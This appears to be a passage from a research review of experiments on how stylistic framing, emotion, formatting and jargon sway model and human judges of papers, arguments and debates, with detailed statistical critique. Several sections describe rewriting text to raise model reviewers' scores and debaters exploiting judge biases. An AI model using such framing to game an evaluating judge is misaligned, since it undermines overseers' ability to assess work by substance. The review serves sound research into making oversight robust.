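The strict prompt required concrete evidence for high ratings and told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. It lowered the rewritten papers' average score from 6.30 to 4.93. Li and colleagues conclude that the prompt did not consistently change the effects of rewriting, partly because the average change across all twelve versions stayed near zero. But gains from the positive versions cancel losses from the negative ones in that average, so it could stay near zero even if reviewers reacted strongly to framing.

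The contrast for evidence framing rose from 0.46 with the standard prompt to 0.72 with the strict one, which told the reviewer to ignore presentation. For novelty it rose from 0.47 to 0.61, and for scope it hardly changed (0.42 and 0.43). Some of the increase may come from the scale. With the standard prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 104 of the 120 originals an 8, which left the positive versions little room to score higher. Still, if the reviewer had followed the instruction, the contrasts should have shrunk, and none of these three did.

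### Repeated and guided rewriting

An author who wants a high score would combine all the favourable changes. When Opus 4.8 combined all six, the score rose by 0.38 points on average, compared with 0.03 when GPT-5.5 followed the same instructions. Opus also produced larger contrasts for most single features. It may be better at framing, or it may have changed the content more.

Repeating the combined rewrite helped Opus a little. With the standard prompt, its gain grew from 0.29 points after one pass to 0.41 after two, and a third pass added almost nothing. Showing the rewriter a review of its first attempt before the second pass did worse on average than a second pass without a review, by 0.01 to 0.07 points.

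Feedback may still help an advocate. Each paper got only one round of review, and the review came from the same model that did the rewriting, so it contained no information about the other reviewers' preferences. A debater in training, by contrast, learns from many verdicts by the judge it has to persuade.

### Why low scores rise and high scores fall

After rewriting, papers that a reviewer had scored low tended to gain points, and papers it had scored high tended to lose them. For the combined rewrites, the average change fell from +1.42 points for originals scored 1 to 3 to −0.88 for those scored 8 to 10. Li and colleagues caution that this pattern may partly reflect the limits of the scale and regression to the mean.

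Regression to the mean happens whenever scores contain chance errors. The papers with the lowest scores include more unlucky ones than lucky ones, so a second review would raise their average even if nobody had changed a word. If scores are equally spread out in both rounds, the expected second score is

second score = M₂ + r × (first score − M₁)

where M₁ and M₂ are the average scores in the two rounds and r is the correlation between a paper's two scores. GPT-5 mini, with the strict prompt, gave the originals an average of 4.27 and GPT-5.5's combined rewrites an average of 4.54. Setting r to 0.5, a value picked to fit, gives these predictions:

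| Original's score | Papers | Predicted score of rewrite | Actual average score of rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54 | 3.91 | 3.89 |
| 5 | 46 | 4.91 | 4.87 |
| 6 | 20 | 5.41 | 5.55 |

An inconsistent reviewer would therefore produce this pattern even if rewriting helped every paper equally. This doesn't prove that inconsistency caused the pattern, but other results support that explanation. Human ratings don't share the model's chance errors, and when the researchers grouped the papers by human rating, most of the pattern disappeared. The combined rewrites gained 0.28 points for papers that people had rated 1 to 3, 0.23 for those rated 4 to 5 and 0.10 for those rated 6 to 7. Low-scored papers also gained from rewrites in opposite directions. The 12 originals that GPT-5.5 scored between 1 and 3 with the standard reviewer prompt gained 0.58 points when GPT-5.5 rewrote them to be more assertive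 and 0.50 when it rewrote them to be more cautious.

The +1.42 figure is also exaggerated, because it weights every combination of reviewer, rewriter and prompt equally, including one whose 6-point gain comes from just two papers.

Reviewing the unchanged papers again would show how much of the change in scores is due to chance. Li and colleagues repeated reviews only in a side check, and most of their comparisons use one review per manuscript. The comparisons between positive and negative versions don't have this problem, because both versions share the same original, and its score cancels out when one version's change is subtracted from the other's.

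### Ideas with the substance removed

A reviewer could resist framing simply by giving every paper the same score. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* tests for this by altering the substance of research ideas as well as their style. Its benchmark, SciStyleBench, starts with 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences, in fields from biology to economics. Each idea comes in 15 versions, written with the model DeepSeek-V3:

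- The three reference versions are the original text, a paraphrase and a plain version without rhetoric.
- Five versions change the style. They are wordier, more visionary, more confident, more insistent on novelty or more focused on applications.
- Three versions change the substance. The "hollow" version keeps the persuasive wording but loses its support, the "flawed" version contains a logical weakness, and the "enriched" version has added substance.
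- Four versions mix these changes, such as a flawed idea in confident language.

Six models score the versions for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. They do so with no background literature, with abstracts from the idea's field, or with 50 abstracts retrieved for that idea.

The benchmark has three measures. The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the version with better substance scores higher: enriched above plain, plain above hollow, and plain above flawed. A tie counts as a failure. The Adversarial Win Rate is the share of pairs in which a strong idea written plainly scores higher than a weak one written persuasively. The Style Bias Index is meant to measure how much a score changes when only the style changes.

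### What the Style Bias Index measures

Let J be the judge's score. For each idea and each of the five scores, the index starts with the difference

(J(styled) − J(plain)) − (J(paraphrase) − J(plain))

It then takes the absolute value and averages over ideas and scores. The formula seems to measure a style's effect relative to the plain version and then subtract the effect of rewording. But J(plain) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels and leaves

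|J(styled) − J(paraphrase)|

The plain version's score does not affect the index. Suppose one idea scores 6 in plain form, 6 as a paraphrase and 7 in a visionary style, and another scores 5, 7 and 6. The visionary scores differ from the paraphrase scores by +1 and −1, so the visionary style has no average effect relative to the paraphrase, but the index is 1.

Because the index takes an absolute value, chance errors add up instead of cancelling. If a judge ignores style but each of its scores has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the expected index is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. When σ is half a point, the expected index is 0.56. The four general-purpose judges averaged 0.566, so noise of that size could account for all of it. Comparing two paraphrases of each idea would supply the missing baseline. Without that baseline, the index can't show how much of the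 change in scores comes from style, and even with it, the index can't show whether a style raises or lowers them.

The index also includes the clarity score, which ought to respond to style. Clarity moved by 1.185 points, more than any other score. If that average covers the same judges, the other four scores moved by about 0.41 points.

A low index doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer recognizes substance, either. With abstracts from the field as background, OpenReviewer, a small model trained to write scientific reviews, had an index of only 0.078, but its Substance Recognition Rate and Adversarial Win Rate were both zero. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* attributes these results to the model's scores collapsing to nearly the same value. Retrieved literature had a similar but milder effect on DeepSeek-V3.2, lowering its index from 0.487 to 0.202 and its Substance Recognition Rate from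 76% to 40%.

### A remedy that mainly helps with substance

The proposed remedy is a small model, SciStyleExtractor, that processes each idea first and writes a note for the judge. The note contains the name of the style, an estimate of how far it departs from neutral, and instructions for avoiding its influence. The table gives averages over the three background conditions, before and after the remedy.

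| Judge | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.979 → 0.624 | 14% → 57% | 12% → 94% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.639 → 0.379 | 80% → 89% | 90% → 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.369 → 0.494 | 62% → 69% | 63% → 83% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.278 → 0.506 | 46% → 88% | 57% → 87% |
| Average | 0.566 → 0.501 | 50% → 76% | 55% → 90% |

The average index fell slightly, but it fell only for the two smaller models and rose for the two larger ones. The remedy's clearest benefit is that judges noticed differences in substance more often. Merely prompting the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring did little, with averages of 0.581, 55% and 57%. The strict prompt in Li and colleagues' experiment also failed.

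A judge could get a perfect Adversarial Win Rate by simply marking down persuasive packaging, because the weaker idea in each pair is always the one that has it. Some judges seem to have done something like this in a variant of the remedy where a general language model wrote the notes. Qwen3.5-4B judged 100% of these pairs correctly, but its average Substance Recognition Rate fell from 80% to 50% and its index doubled to 1.28. Zhou and colleagues' trained judges may have done the same. Pairing strong ideas in persuasive packaging with plainly written weak ones would test whether judges are just penalizing the packaging.

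The stylistic versions also changed the content more often than the average suggests. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* reports in its text that annotators found the scientific substance preserved in 93.1% of 320 pairs, but its results table gives 92.5% for 240 pairs. The rate was 97.5% for paraphrases but 87.5% for the version that combined visionary, novelty and application language, which altered five of 40 ideas. The annotators' definition of substance covered the research question, method and contribution but not certainty, so an overconfident version could count as preserving the substance even if it claimed more than the original.

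Style can matter to a research programme that funds only the top-ranked ideas. When the researchers ranked all 600 ideas in each style, 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30 differed from the ranking of the plain versions. This comparison again lacks a baseline showing how many ideas small random changes in score would move across the cutoff.

### Bold abstracts and citations

Both experiments assign the style, so they can measure its effect on a reviewer, subject to the doubts about whether the content stayed the same. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, began with a similar experiment but used it to build a tool for measuring style. They wanted to know how boldly each abstract was written, given what the paper found, across 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025.

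A model extracted the methods and results from each paper. Another wrote 30 new abstracts from that material in the manner of 30 characters, including a sleep-deprived PhD student and well-known researchers. GPT-4o then compared the real abstract with each of the 30 and picked the one that made stronger claims. The researchers converted the outcomes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each abstract a strength π such that

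P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The rhetorical score is the logarithm of π. An abstract that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the comparisons between them. When people judged 69 of the pairs, their majority choice matched the model's for 88.4% of those pairs.

In the experimental part, Qiu and colleagues produced 30 abstracts, holding the results fixed and varying the character. The abstracts ranged from very cautious to very bold. But the judge reported only which abstract claimed more, not which paper was better. This would be a manipulation check in other rewrite experiments, and it can't show whether bold writing wins approval.

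The link to citations is only correlational, because the authors chose their own style. Papers with a rhetorical score one point higher had about 25 more citations on average, after adjustment for review scores, research area and year. A review score one point higher went with about 89 more citations. The adjustment doesn't account for the possibility that researchers at famous laboratories may write more boldly and also attract more readers, or that authors may save their boldest language for problems that many people care about.

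Qiu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the rhetorical score and human reviewers' scores (−0.015). The two studies differ too much to tell whether this conflicts with the effects on model reviewers. For example, Li and colleagues rewrote entire papers, while the rhetorical score describes only the abstract. Bolder abstracts could also raise scores without producing a correlation, if authors with weaker results write more boldly and the weaker results lower their scores by a similar amount.

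Two-thirds of the study's 30 characters wrote bolder abstracts than the human authors had, and the researchers found cautious characters much harder to create than bold ones. Belem and colleagues saw a similar shift toward bolder claims when models paraphrased scientific findings. A language-model rewrite meant to change only a paper's vocabulary may therefore make its claims bolder too.

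## The same rewrites shown to people and to models

A direct comparison of how style affects people and models requires both to read the same rewrites. If they read different texts, any difference in their reactions may come from the texts. Economists preferred professionally edited papers and model reviewers preferred boldly framed ones, but those results can't establish whether style affects people or models more.

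Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, made such a comparison with emotional language. They started with 250 pairs of arguments (150 in English, 100 in German) from parliamentary debates, an online debate portal and a collection of short written arguments. The two arguments in a pair take the same side but give different reasons, and one was meant to be more emotional. In a pair supporting a British bill against pet theft, for example, one speaker describes dogs vanishing from gardens and calls the current law an insult to their owners, while the other cites more than 12,000 dog thefts in five years.

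GPT-4o rewrote the emotional argument to be less emotional and the plain argument to be more emotional. Judges then compared four pairings and said each time which argument was more convincing, or that the two were equal:

- the emotional original and the plain original
- the toned-down rewrite and the plain original
- the emotional original and the heightened rewrite
- the toned-down rewrite and the heightened rewrite

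### Why no argument faces its own original

Chen and Eger never asked readers to choose between an argument and its rewrite, because they wanted to limit the influence of readers' beliefs about whether emotion should make an argument more convincing. Readers have little except tone to choose by when two texts make the same claims, whereas a rival argument lets them weigh different reasons too.

This makes the test less sensitive, because an argument can become much less convincing and still beat a weak rival, without changing the ranking. The protection is also incomplete, because each reader judged all four pairings and so saw both versions of every argument, though never side by side. Readers also said which argument in each pair stirred stronger emotions, which may have drawn their attention to tone.

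### How often people's rankings changed

Five people judged each pairing. Chen and Eger compared how each person ranked the originals with how that person ranked the other three pairings. They counted a change as positive if an argument did better when it was more emotional relative to its rival, and as negative if it did worse.

About 54% to 62% of rankings stayed the same, depending on the source of the arguments. In the three sets of parliamentary debates, positive changes outnumbered negative ones by 8 percentage points on average, though the gap varied. In British debates about war and migration, 25% of rankings changed in the positive direction, which leaves about 19% for the negative. In German debates on the same subjects, 20% changed in the positive direction and 60% stayed the same, so positive and negative changes were almost equally common.

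On the online portal, about 18% of rankings changed in the positive direction and about 18% in the negative. Among the short German arguments, which defend statements such as "sharks can get cancer", 14% changed in the positive direction and 30% in the negative. Chen and Eger suggest that these topics often call for factual evidence, so emotion helps less or even hurts.

### Changes in content and in emotion

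The wording of the rewrites suggests another explanation for the German result. The plain original of one argument about sharks includes its best evidence, that scientists have already found cancer in them. The emotional rewrite describes sharks as majestic and the disease as cruel, but leaves out the scientists' finding. Chen and Eger present this as a case of emotion making an argument less convincing, but a reader may have preferred the original because it included the evidence.

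Their example of emotion helping has the opposite problem, because the emotional version contains more information. That version, a speech about Ukrainian refugees, mentions "millions in donations" to one association, while the toned-down version mentions only "financial contributions".

These changes are compatible with the high average rating for content, which was 4.5 out of 5. Three people rated each of 50 originals and their rewrites. A rating of 5 meant identical content in a different tone, and 4 meant the same claims with minor differences in content. The instructions asked GPT-4o for the same stance, topic, style and length but did not explicitly require it to keep every reason, so a rewrite could follow them and still lose some.

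How much the emotion changed also varied. The table shows a score based on how often readers found each version more emotional than the texts they compared it with. Higher scores mean stronger emotion, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Source | Emotional original | Toned down | Plain original | Heightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British debates, family and animals | 0.15 | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0.27 |
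| British debates, war and migration | 0.05 | −0.31 | −0.03 | 0.29 |
| German debates, war and migration | 0.32 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| English online portal | −0.06 | −0.18 | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Short German arguments | −0.38 | −0.46 | 0.08 | 0.76 |

All ten changes went in the intended direction, but toning down the emotion hardly changed the short German arguments (−0.38 to −0.46) or those from the online portal (−0.06 to −0.18). In the short German arguments, readers found the supposedly plain originals more emotional than the supposedly emotional ones. Some rankings may therefore have stayed the same because the rewrite removed little emotion, rather than because readers ignored emotion.

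### Changes that emotion did not cause

Chen and Eger did not measure how often a reader ranks the same two arguments differently on a second reading, so they can't attribute all the changed rankings to emotion.

A simple calculation shows how much of the change inconsistency could explain. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that a reader prefers one argument, prefers the other or calls them equal. If the reader judges the same pair twice and the two judgments are independent, the probability of giving the same ranking is

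p₁² + p₂² + p₃²

Suppose a reader gives their usual ranking 75% of the time and each of the other two 12.5% of the time. The probability that two of their rankings match is then 0.5625 + 0.0156 + 0.0156, or about 59%. Such a reader would be as consistent as the people in the experiment, even while paying no attention to emotion.

The difference between positive and negative changes is better evidence of an effect. A reader is as likely to give an unusual ranking to the originals as to a rewritten pairing, so inconsistency alone should produce equal numbers of positive and negative changes. But among the short German arguments, negative changes were twice as common as positive ones, which inconsistency can't easily explain.

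GPT-4o's tidier prose should cause little imbalance either, because it helps the toned-down version in one pairing and the heightened version in another. But tidying can still increase the total number of changes, and losses of evidence may not balance out.

### Eleven models on the same arguments

Chen and Eger gave the same pairings to eleven models from OpenAI and the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, all released in 2024 or earlier. About 48% to 68% of rankings stayed the same, depending on the model, and the human figure falls within that range. Positive changes outnumbered negative ones for every model except Qwen2.5-7B.

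That average covers three prompts, and for two models the direction depended on the prompt. When the prompt included a sample answer that criticised an argument for logical fallacies, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Qwen model reacted negatively to emotion more often than positively. Chen and Eger suggest that the sample answer may have led the models to treat emotion as a fallacy. People saw no such sample answer, so the prompt may partly explain a model's apparent reaction to emotion.

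The human percentages also come from single judgments, whereas each model ranking is the majority verdict of five runs, or a tie if there was no majority. Voting removes much of the random variation. Suppose the inconsistent reader from the calculation above has a usual ranking that names a winner. Two of their single judgments would agree 59% of the time, but the majority verdicts of two sets of five independent judgments would agree about 81% of the time. If a model and a person both keep 60% of their rankings, the model may therefore be reacting more strongly to the rewrites. A fair comparison would use single runs for the models or repeated judgments from people.

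### Similar averages and different judgments

People and a model can change the same number of rankings without changing the same ones. If each changes 40 out of 100, they might change the same 40. But if their reactions are unrelated, they will have only about 16 changes in common (40% of 40).

Chen and Eger tested agreement on individual cases by checking how well each model predicted the human majority. In one task, the model predicted which argument people found more convincing. In the other, changes in the model's own judgments served as predictions of whether emotion had helped, hurt or made no difference. They scored the predictions with macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the three possible answers. An answer's F1 score combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with the share of that answer's true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1, and random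 guessing gives about a third.

The paper reports scores from 0.32 to 0.49, although the lowest in its full results is 0.27. GPT-4o did best overall, with 0.49 for English rankings and 0.41 for the effect of emotion on them. These figures use each model's most successful prompt, so scores might be lower with a prompt chosen in advance.

Disagreement among the readers explains some of the low scores. All five readers gave the same ranking for only 10.2% of pairings. At least three agreed on 77.9%, but five people choosing at random among three answers would produce a majority 63% of the time. No model could predict such an unstable majority perfectly. Testing how well one reader predicts the majority of the others would show how much of the shortfall is specific to models.

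The average results therefore can't justify replacing human judges with models in an experiment on individual arguments. A debater trained against a model judge may learn to use emotion in the arguments where emotion persuades the model, and people may react differently to those arguments.

### Formatting and added references

Soumik also gave people and models the same texts, but asked them different questions. The two people chose the answer they would prefer to read and use, and neither declared a tie. The models judged which answer was better, and some declared ties. Ties affect the comparison because they lower the share of Markdown choices without being choices of prose.

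| Judge | Chose Markdown | Chose prose | Markdown share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 97% |

Without ties, GPT-4o matches the human average, and Llama's preference for Markdown is about as strong as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Llama is 39 percentage points above people when ties are left out, but only 17 points above them in Soumik's figures, which include ties. The human average is also uncertain, because one volunteer chose Markdown 63% of the time and another 50%. Soumik excluded the choices of a third volunteer, who picked the first answer in all 30 pairs.

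*VoirDire* reuses texts from *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier comparison of people and models. Some of the rewrites add rich formatting, and others add references, such as an invented citation of National Geographic in the answer about night and day. Either kind can also reword or expand the answer.

The reuse in *VoirDire* involved only models, and the reported effects varied widely with the method used to combine the ten models' scores into one. With a simple average, formatting changed the combined score by 0.51 points and references changed it by 0.33. With a majority vote, the changes were 0.92 and 0.82, and with the paper's proposed method they were 0.30 and 0.23. Like the Style Bias Index, all these figures include random variation and ignore the direction of the changes.

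A further test in *VoirDire* makes it less clear that the models were reacting to the particular feature. Adjusting the panel with examples of added icons reduced its sensitivity to invented references as much as using examples of invented references did. The models may treat both features as signs of quality. But some models may simply change their scores whenever a text changes, and giving those models less influence would make the panel less sensitive to any rewrite.

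### Why the results do not fit on one list

The effects in this literature can't all be ranked by size, because they don't all measure the same thing. For example, the 35% flip rate in Tripathi and colleagues' direct comparisons isn't comparable to the 8.6-percentage-point shift that Liu and colleagues report.

The 35% is a share of cases in which an answer had lost, so its effect on a debater's overall win rate depends on how often the debater was already winning. Suppose a rewrite reverses 35% of a debater's losses and none of the wins. A debater who used to win half of all debates would now win 67.5%, a gain of 17.5 percentage points. A debater who used to win 80% would now win 87%, a gain of 7 points.

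A change in rating points can't be converted into a flip rate either, unless we know how far apart the answers' scores were. If confident wording adds 0.4 points to any answer, adding it to the losing answers will reverse every verdict when they trail by 0.2 points and none when they trail by a full point. An experimenter who chooses closely matched answers will therefore report a much higher flip rate for the same judge and the same style.

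Converting results to a common statistic helps only when the tasks match. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) does this for labels instead of style. People and models chose between passages by GPT-4 and passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, with the authorship labels either correct or swapped. The study reports the effect of swapping them as Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions:

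h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The effect, measured as h, was 0.277 for people and 0.703 for models. A rise from 50% to 64% gives an h of about 0.28, and a rise from 50% to 82% gives about 0.70. Both kinds of judge chose between the same kinds of passage under the same labels, so the figures are evidence that the labels affected these models more than these people. Converting Chen and Eger's changed rankings and Soumik's Markdown choices to h would not support a similar conclusion, because the differences in questions, ties and number of judgments would remain.

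## Debates in which one side's speeches are rewritten

Liu and colleagues tested whether an advocate's style still influences people when an opponent argues for a different answer. They wrote debates about detective stories, changed the style of one side's speeches, and compared how often that side won.

### How the experiment worked

The four stories concern a missing quarterback, a stolen necklace, a stolen briefcase and a stolen school trophy. In every debate, one language-model debater accuses the real culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect. For this suspect, Liu and colleagues chose the innocent character with the highest number of "guilty" votes minus "innocent" votes from readers on a mystery website.

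Each side gives three speeches. It first retells the facts, then accuses its suspect, and then rebuts the other side's accusation. The model follows a content plan, which covers what to argue in each speech and which facts to use, and a style plan, which covers how to put the argument.

Liu and colleagues first generated an ordinary debate for each story. They then regenerated one side's accusation and rebuttal with one of four treatments:

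- verbosity, which makes the speeches longer
- jargon, which adds legal and technical terms
- anchoring, which keeps returning to one early point as the standard for judging everything else
- fallacies, such as misrepresenting the opponent's position

All the other speeches stayed unchanged. Each side received each treatment in two versions, which makes 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

Each participant read one debate, without the original story, and decided which side was accusing the real culprit. A correct choice earned a 50-cent bonus. Of the 400 people who finished, Liu and colleagues kept 369. They excluded two who failed a question about the story and 29 who read faster than 400 words a minute, a limit that their preregistered plan did not mention.

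### Why both sides get the treatment

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) uses a simpler design. One model explains the correct answer neutrally, another defends a false answer forcefully, and a third acts as judge and picks an answer. Because the false answer always has the forceful style, the design can't show whether a judge that picks it was persuaded by the style or found the answer more plausible anyway.

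Liu and colleagues gave each treatment to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others. Let a and b be the strength of the ordinary speeches for sides A and B, and let a′ and b′ be their strength after treatment. Side A's lead is a′ − b when A gets the treatment and a − b′ when B gets it. Half the difference is

½[(a′ − b) − (a − b′)] = ½[(a′ − a) + (b′ − b)]

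The result is the average gain from the treatment. If side A has the better case, that advantage raises a and a′ equally and cancels out. Side A always speaks first. It accuses the culprit in two stories and the innocent suspect in the other two, so the side accusing the culprit speaks first in half the stories.

### A shift of 8.6 points

Liu and colleagues estimated the effect with a logistic regression:

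log-odds of choosing side A = α + βX

X is +1 if side A has the treatment, −1 if side B has it and 0 in an ordinary debate. They converted β into a shift in percentage points with

Δ = ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

where σ turns log-odds into a probability. The shift was 8.6 points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

If two sides would split the verdicts evenly without the treatment, α is 0, and a shift of 8.6 points means that side A wins 58.6% of the time when it has the treatment and 41.4% when its opponent has it. The treatment multiplies a side's odds of winning by 0.586 / 0.414, or about 1.4. The study's own estimate of this odds ratio is 1.44.

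The raw results are less symmetrical than the model.

| Debate | Participants | Chose side A | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| Side A manipulated | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Side B manipulated | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

Side A did slightly worse with the treatment than in the ordinary debates, while side B did much better with it. Only 72 people read an ordinary debate, so chance could just about explain the mismatch with the model. The 8.6-point figure barely depends on that group, because half the difference between 66.9% and 49.7% is also 8.6. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a side does better when it has the treatment than when its opponent has it, but weaker evidence that a side does better with the treatment than with ordinary speeches.

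The treatments did not make verdicts less accurate overall. The reported figures imply that about 51% of verdicts were correct in the ordinary debates and about 52% in the manipulated ones. By design, the treatments helped the correct side as often as the incorrect side, so their effects on accuracy could cancel out. Accuracy in the ordinary debates was also close to chance, so it had little room to fall.

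### What each treatment changed

| Treatment | Change to the speeches | Shift in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | A second reason, with its own facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | One interpretation placed first and repeated later | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Legal and technical wording | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Faulty reasoning from the same facts | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

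None of the four shifts is statistically significant on its own. Each estimate depends mainly on about 75 people, and a sample of that size would detect a true shift of 8.6 points only about a third of the time. The study found no evidence that the treatments differ in strength, but it was too small to show that they are equally strong.

The verbosity result is the largest and the hardest to attribute to style, because the content plan added two sentences of facts and reasoning to both the accusation and the rebuttal. In the necklace story, the main reason to suspect Colonel Barrow is that he went near the bedroom where the necklace lay, and the added reason is that his baggy suit had large pockets. One participant who sided with a verbose accusation of the colonel explained that it "highlights the colonel's baggy suit with large pockets". That participant seems to have responded to the added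 reason, and a careful judge might do the same.

The fallacies changed the reasoning while keeping the facts. In one example from the instructions, a debater infers from a single outburst at a coworker what a defendant was capable of on the night of the crime. A judge who accepts this inference has made a mistake about the argument's content. Bad reasoning should lose a debater votes, so even no change in the votes would be worrying. Anchoring is closer to a change of emphasis, but a debater who uses it also tells the judge which evidence should count most, and an opponent could dispute that.

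Only the use of jargon was meant to leave both the evidence and the reasoning unchanged, but the debater was also instructed to imply that technical language made its interpretation more rigorous. In one sample sentence, a discrepancy matters little "under a materiality analysis", which suggests that somebody carried out such an analysis. The style plan prohibited changes to the facts and the stated certainty, but the two validation steps checked only the quality of the debates and their influence on model judges, not whether the content had stayed the same. The jargon estimate is therefore the study's best evidence about style, and it is compatible with a large effect or none.

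### Selecting the versions that worked

Liu and colleagues had six language models judge each debate before showing it to people. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model switched its verdict from the ordinary debate to favor the manipulated side, and no model switched away from that side. Otherwise they regenerated the debate.

A version with no real effect can pass this test. Suppose three models chose each side in the ordinary debate, and each model has a 10% chance of switching at random. The probability that at least one switches towards the manipulated side and none switches away is

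(1 − 0.9³) × 0.9³ = 0.198

About one in five ineffective versions would pass, and new versions are generated until one passes. The fact that all 64 manipulated debates passed is therefore no evidence that the treatments work on models.

The models' individual verdicts also suggest that some switches had little to do with the treatment. Each of the eight combinations of story and manipulated side had eight debates, and in six combinations, one model switched in all eight, whatever the treatment. In the trophy story, for example, five models already sided with the culprit's accuser in the ordinary debate, so only Gemini 2.5 Flash could switch to that side. All eight versions passed because it did. Gemini may have been easy to persuade, but if its one verdict on the ordinary debate was a fluke, almost any new version would have passed.

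The selection inflates the human result if some versions are more persuasive than others and the models respond to some of the same differences as people. Suppose half of all versions shift people's verdicts by 10 points and half have no effect, for an average of 5 points. If the effective versions are twice as likely to pass, they make up two-thirds of those kept, and the average rises to 6.7 points. Random switches by models would not by themselves create an effect on people.

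Something other than style may explain the difference in persuasiveness. A new draft may explain the evidence better than the old one, and the selection favours such drafts too. Liu and colleagues didn't regenerate any speeches in the ordinary style, so they can't tell how much of the shift comes from choosing among drafts. A neutral control would have to pass the same six-model test, because otherwise only the styled speeches would benefit from selection.

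For some purposes, selection makes the experiment more realistic, because a debater trained to win also keeps whatever has persuaded a judge before. The 8.6 points are an estimate of the effect selected speeches can have, and a typical speech with jargon or extra words may have a smaller one.

### An opponent who does not answer the new speech

Liu and colleagues write that presentation can influence judgments even when the other side has a chance to respond. But in their debates, the other side never responded to the manipulated speech. Its rebuttal was the same one the model had written for the ordinary debate, in answer to a fixed summary of the accusation.

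Keeping the opponent's words fixed is good experimental practice, since otherwise a change in the reply could explain the change in the verdict. But it also prevents the opponent from responding to the rewritten speech, which is the protection that debate is supposed to provide. A debater would normally correct a misrepresentation of their position and try to refute a second reason given by the other side. The experiment can't show how much of the effect would remain after such replies.

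### What four stories can show

The regression has no term for the story or the individual debate, so it treats the 369 verdicts as independent. The interval for the 8.6 points comes from resampling participants. It therefore reflects how the result might vary with other readers of these debates, but not with other stories. Jackson and Jacobs raised the same problem about single pairs of messages.

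Accuracy varied greatly between stories. Among the participants who explained their verdicts, 72% were right about the quarterback and 29% about the briefcase. This should not bias the estimated shift much, because both sides of each story got the treatment about equally often. But it undermines the finding that people were more accurate when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63%, compared with 41%). The accuser spoke first in only two of the four stories, so the difference could be due to the stories rather than the speaking order.

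A rough calculation shows how much uncertainty the small number of stories adds. Each story supplied about 74 verdicts on manipulated debates, so an estimate of the shift for each story would have a standard error of nearly 6 points. Averaging the four estimates gives a standard error of about 3. With four stories, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 1.96. The interval would typically run from about −1 to 18 points if the true effect were the same in every story, and it would be wider if the effect varied. Liu and colleagues have released the participants' responses, so others can run this analysis on the real data.

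### People who noticed the manipulation

After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about bias in the debate. Of the 297 who read a manipulated debate, 88 correctly identified the manipulated side. Those 88 had chosen that side 48% of the time, while the others had chosen it 63% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising bias may lead people to discount an argument.

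That is only a correlation, and the influence could run the other way, since someone who has just rejected a side's case may be more likely to call that side biased. The answers were also unreliable, because 55% of those who read a manipulated debate reported bias, but so did 49% of those who read an ordinary one. The 88 were not meaningfully better at identifying the manipulated side (52%, compared with 51%). An experiment that warned a random half of the participants about the treatments before they read would show whether recognizing them helps.

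### Other experiments inside debates

Few experiments change the delivery of a debate while keeping the arguments fixed. *The New Videomalaise* (Mutz and Reeves, 2005) came close in a study of television viewers. Two actors played candidates for a seat in Indiana and recorded a civil and an uncivil version of each exchange, with the same positions and arguments, according to *Hostile political TV leads to negative attitudes about politics*, from Ohio State News. But the civil version also contained extra polite phrases. In one, quoted by Good Authority, a candidate says he is glad that his opponent has raised an issue, which concedes that the issue deserves attention.

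Across three experiments, incivility reduced viewers' trust in politics, while polite disagreement did not. Mutz and Reeves measured trust rather than who won, and they varied both candidates' tone together, so their results don't show whether rudeness helps the candidate who uses it. The effect may also be weaker in writing. They cite an earlier study in which printed accounts of incivility in Congress had effects in the expected direction, but the effects were not statistically significant.

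Experiments with model judges usually change something other than style. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) kept the speeches the same but changed the labels for the two sides, such as "Pro" and "Con" or "A" and "B". The labels affected the verdicts of GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debaters with higher word limits persuaded model judges more easily, but a higher limit also leaves room for more reasons. It also compared debaters who could only quote a source text with debaters who could add their own arguments. The added arguments made debaters defending wrong answers more persuasive and judges less accurate. This result doesn't isolate style either, because the added arguments changed the content as well as the wording.

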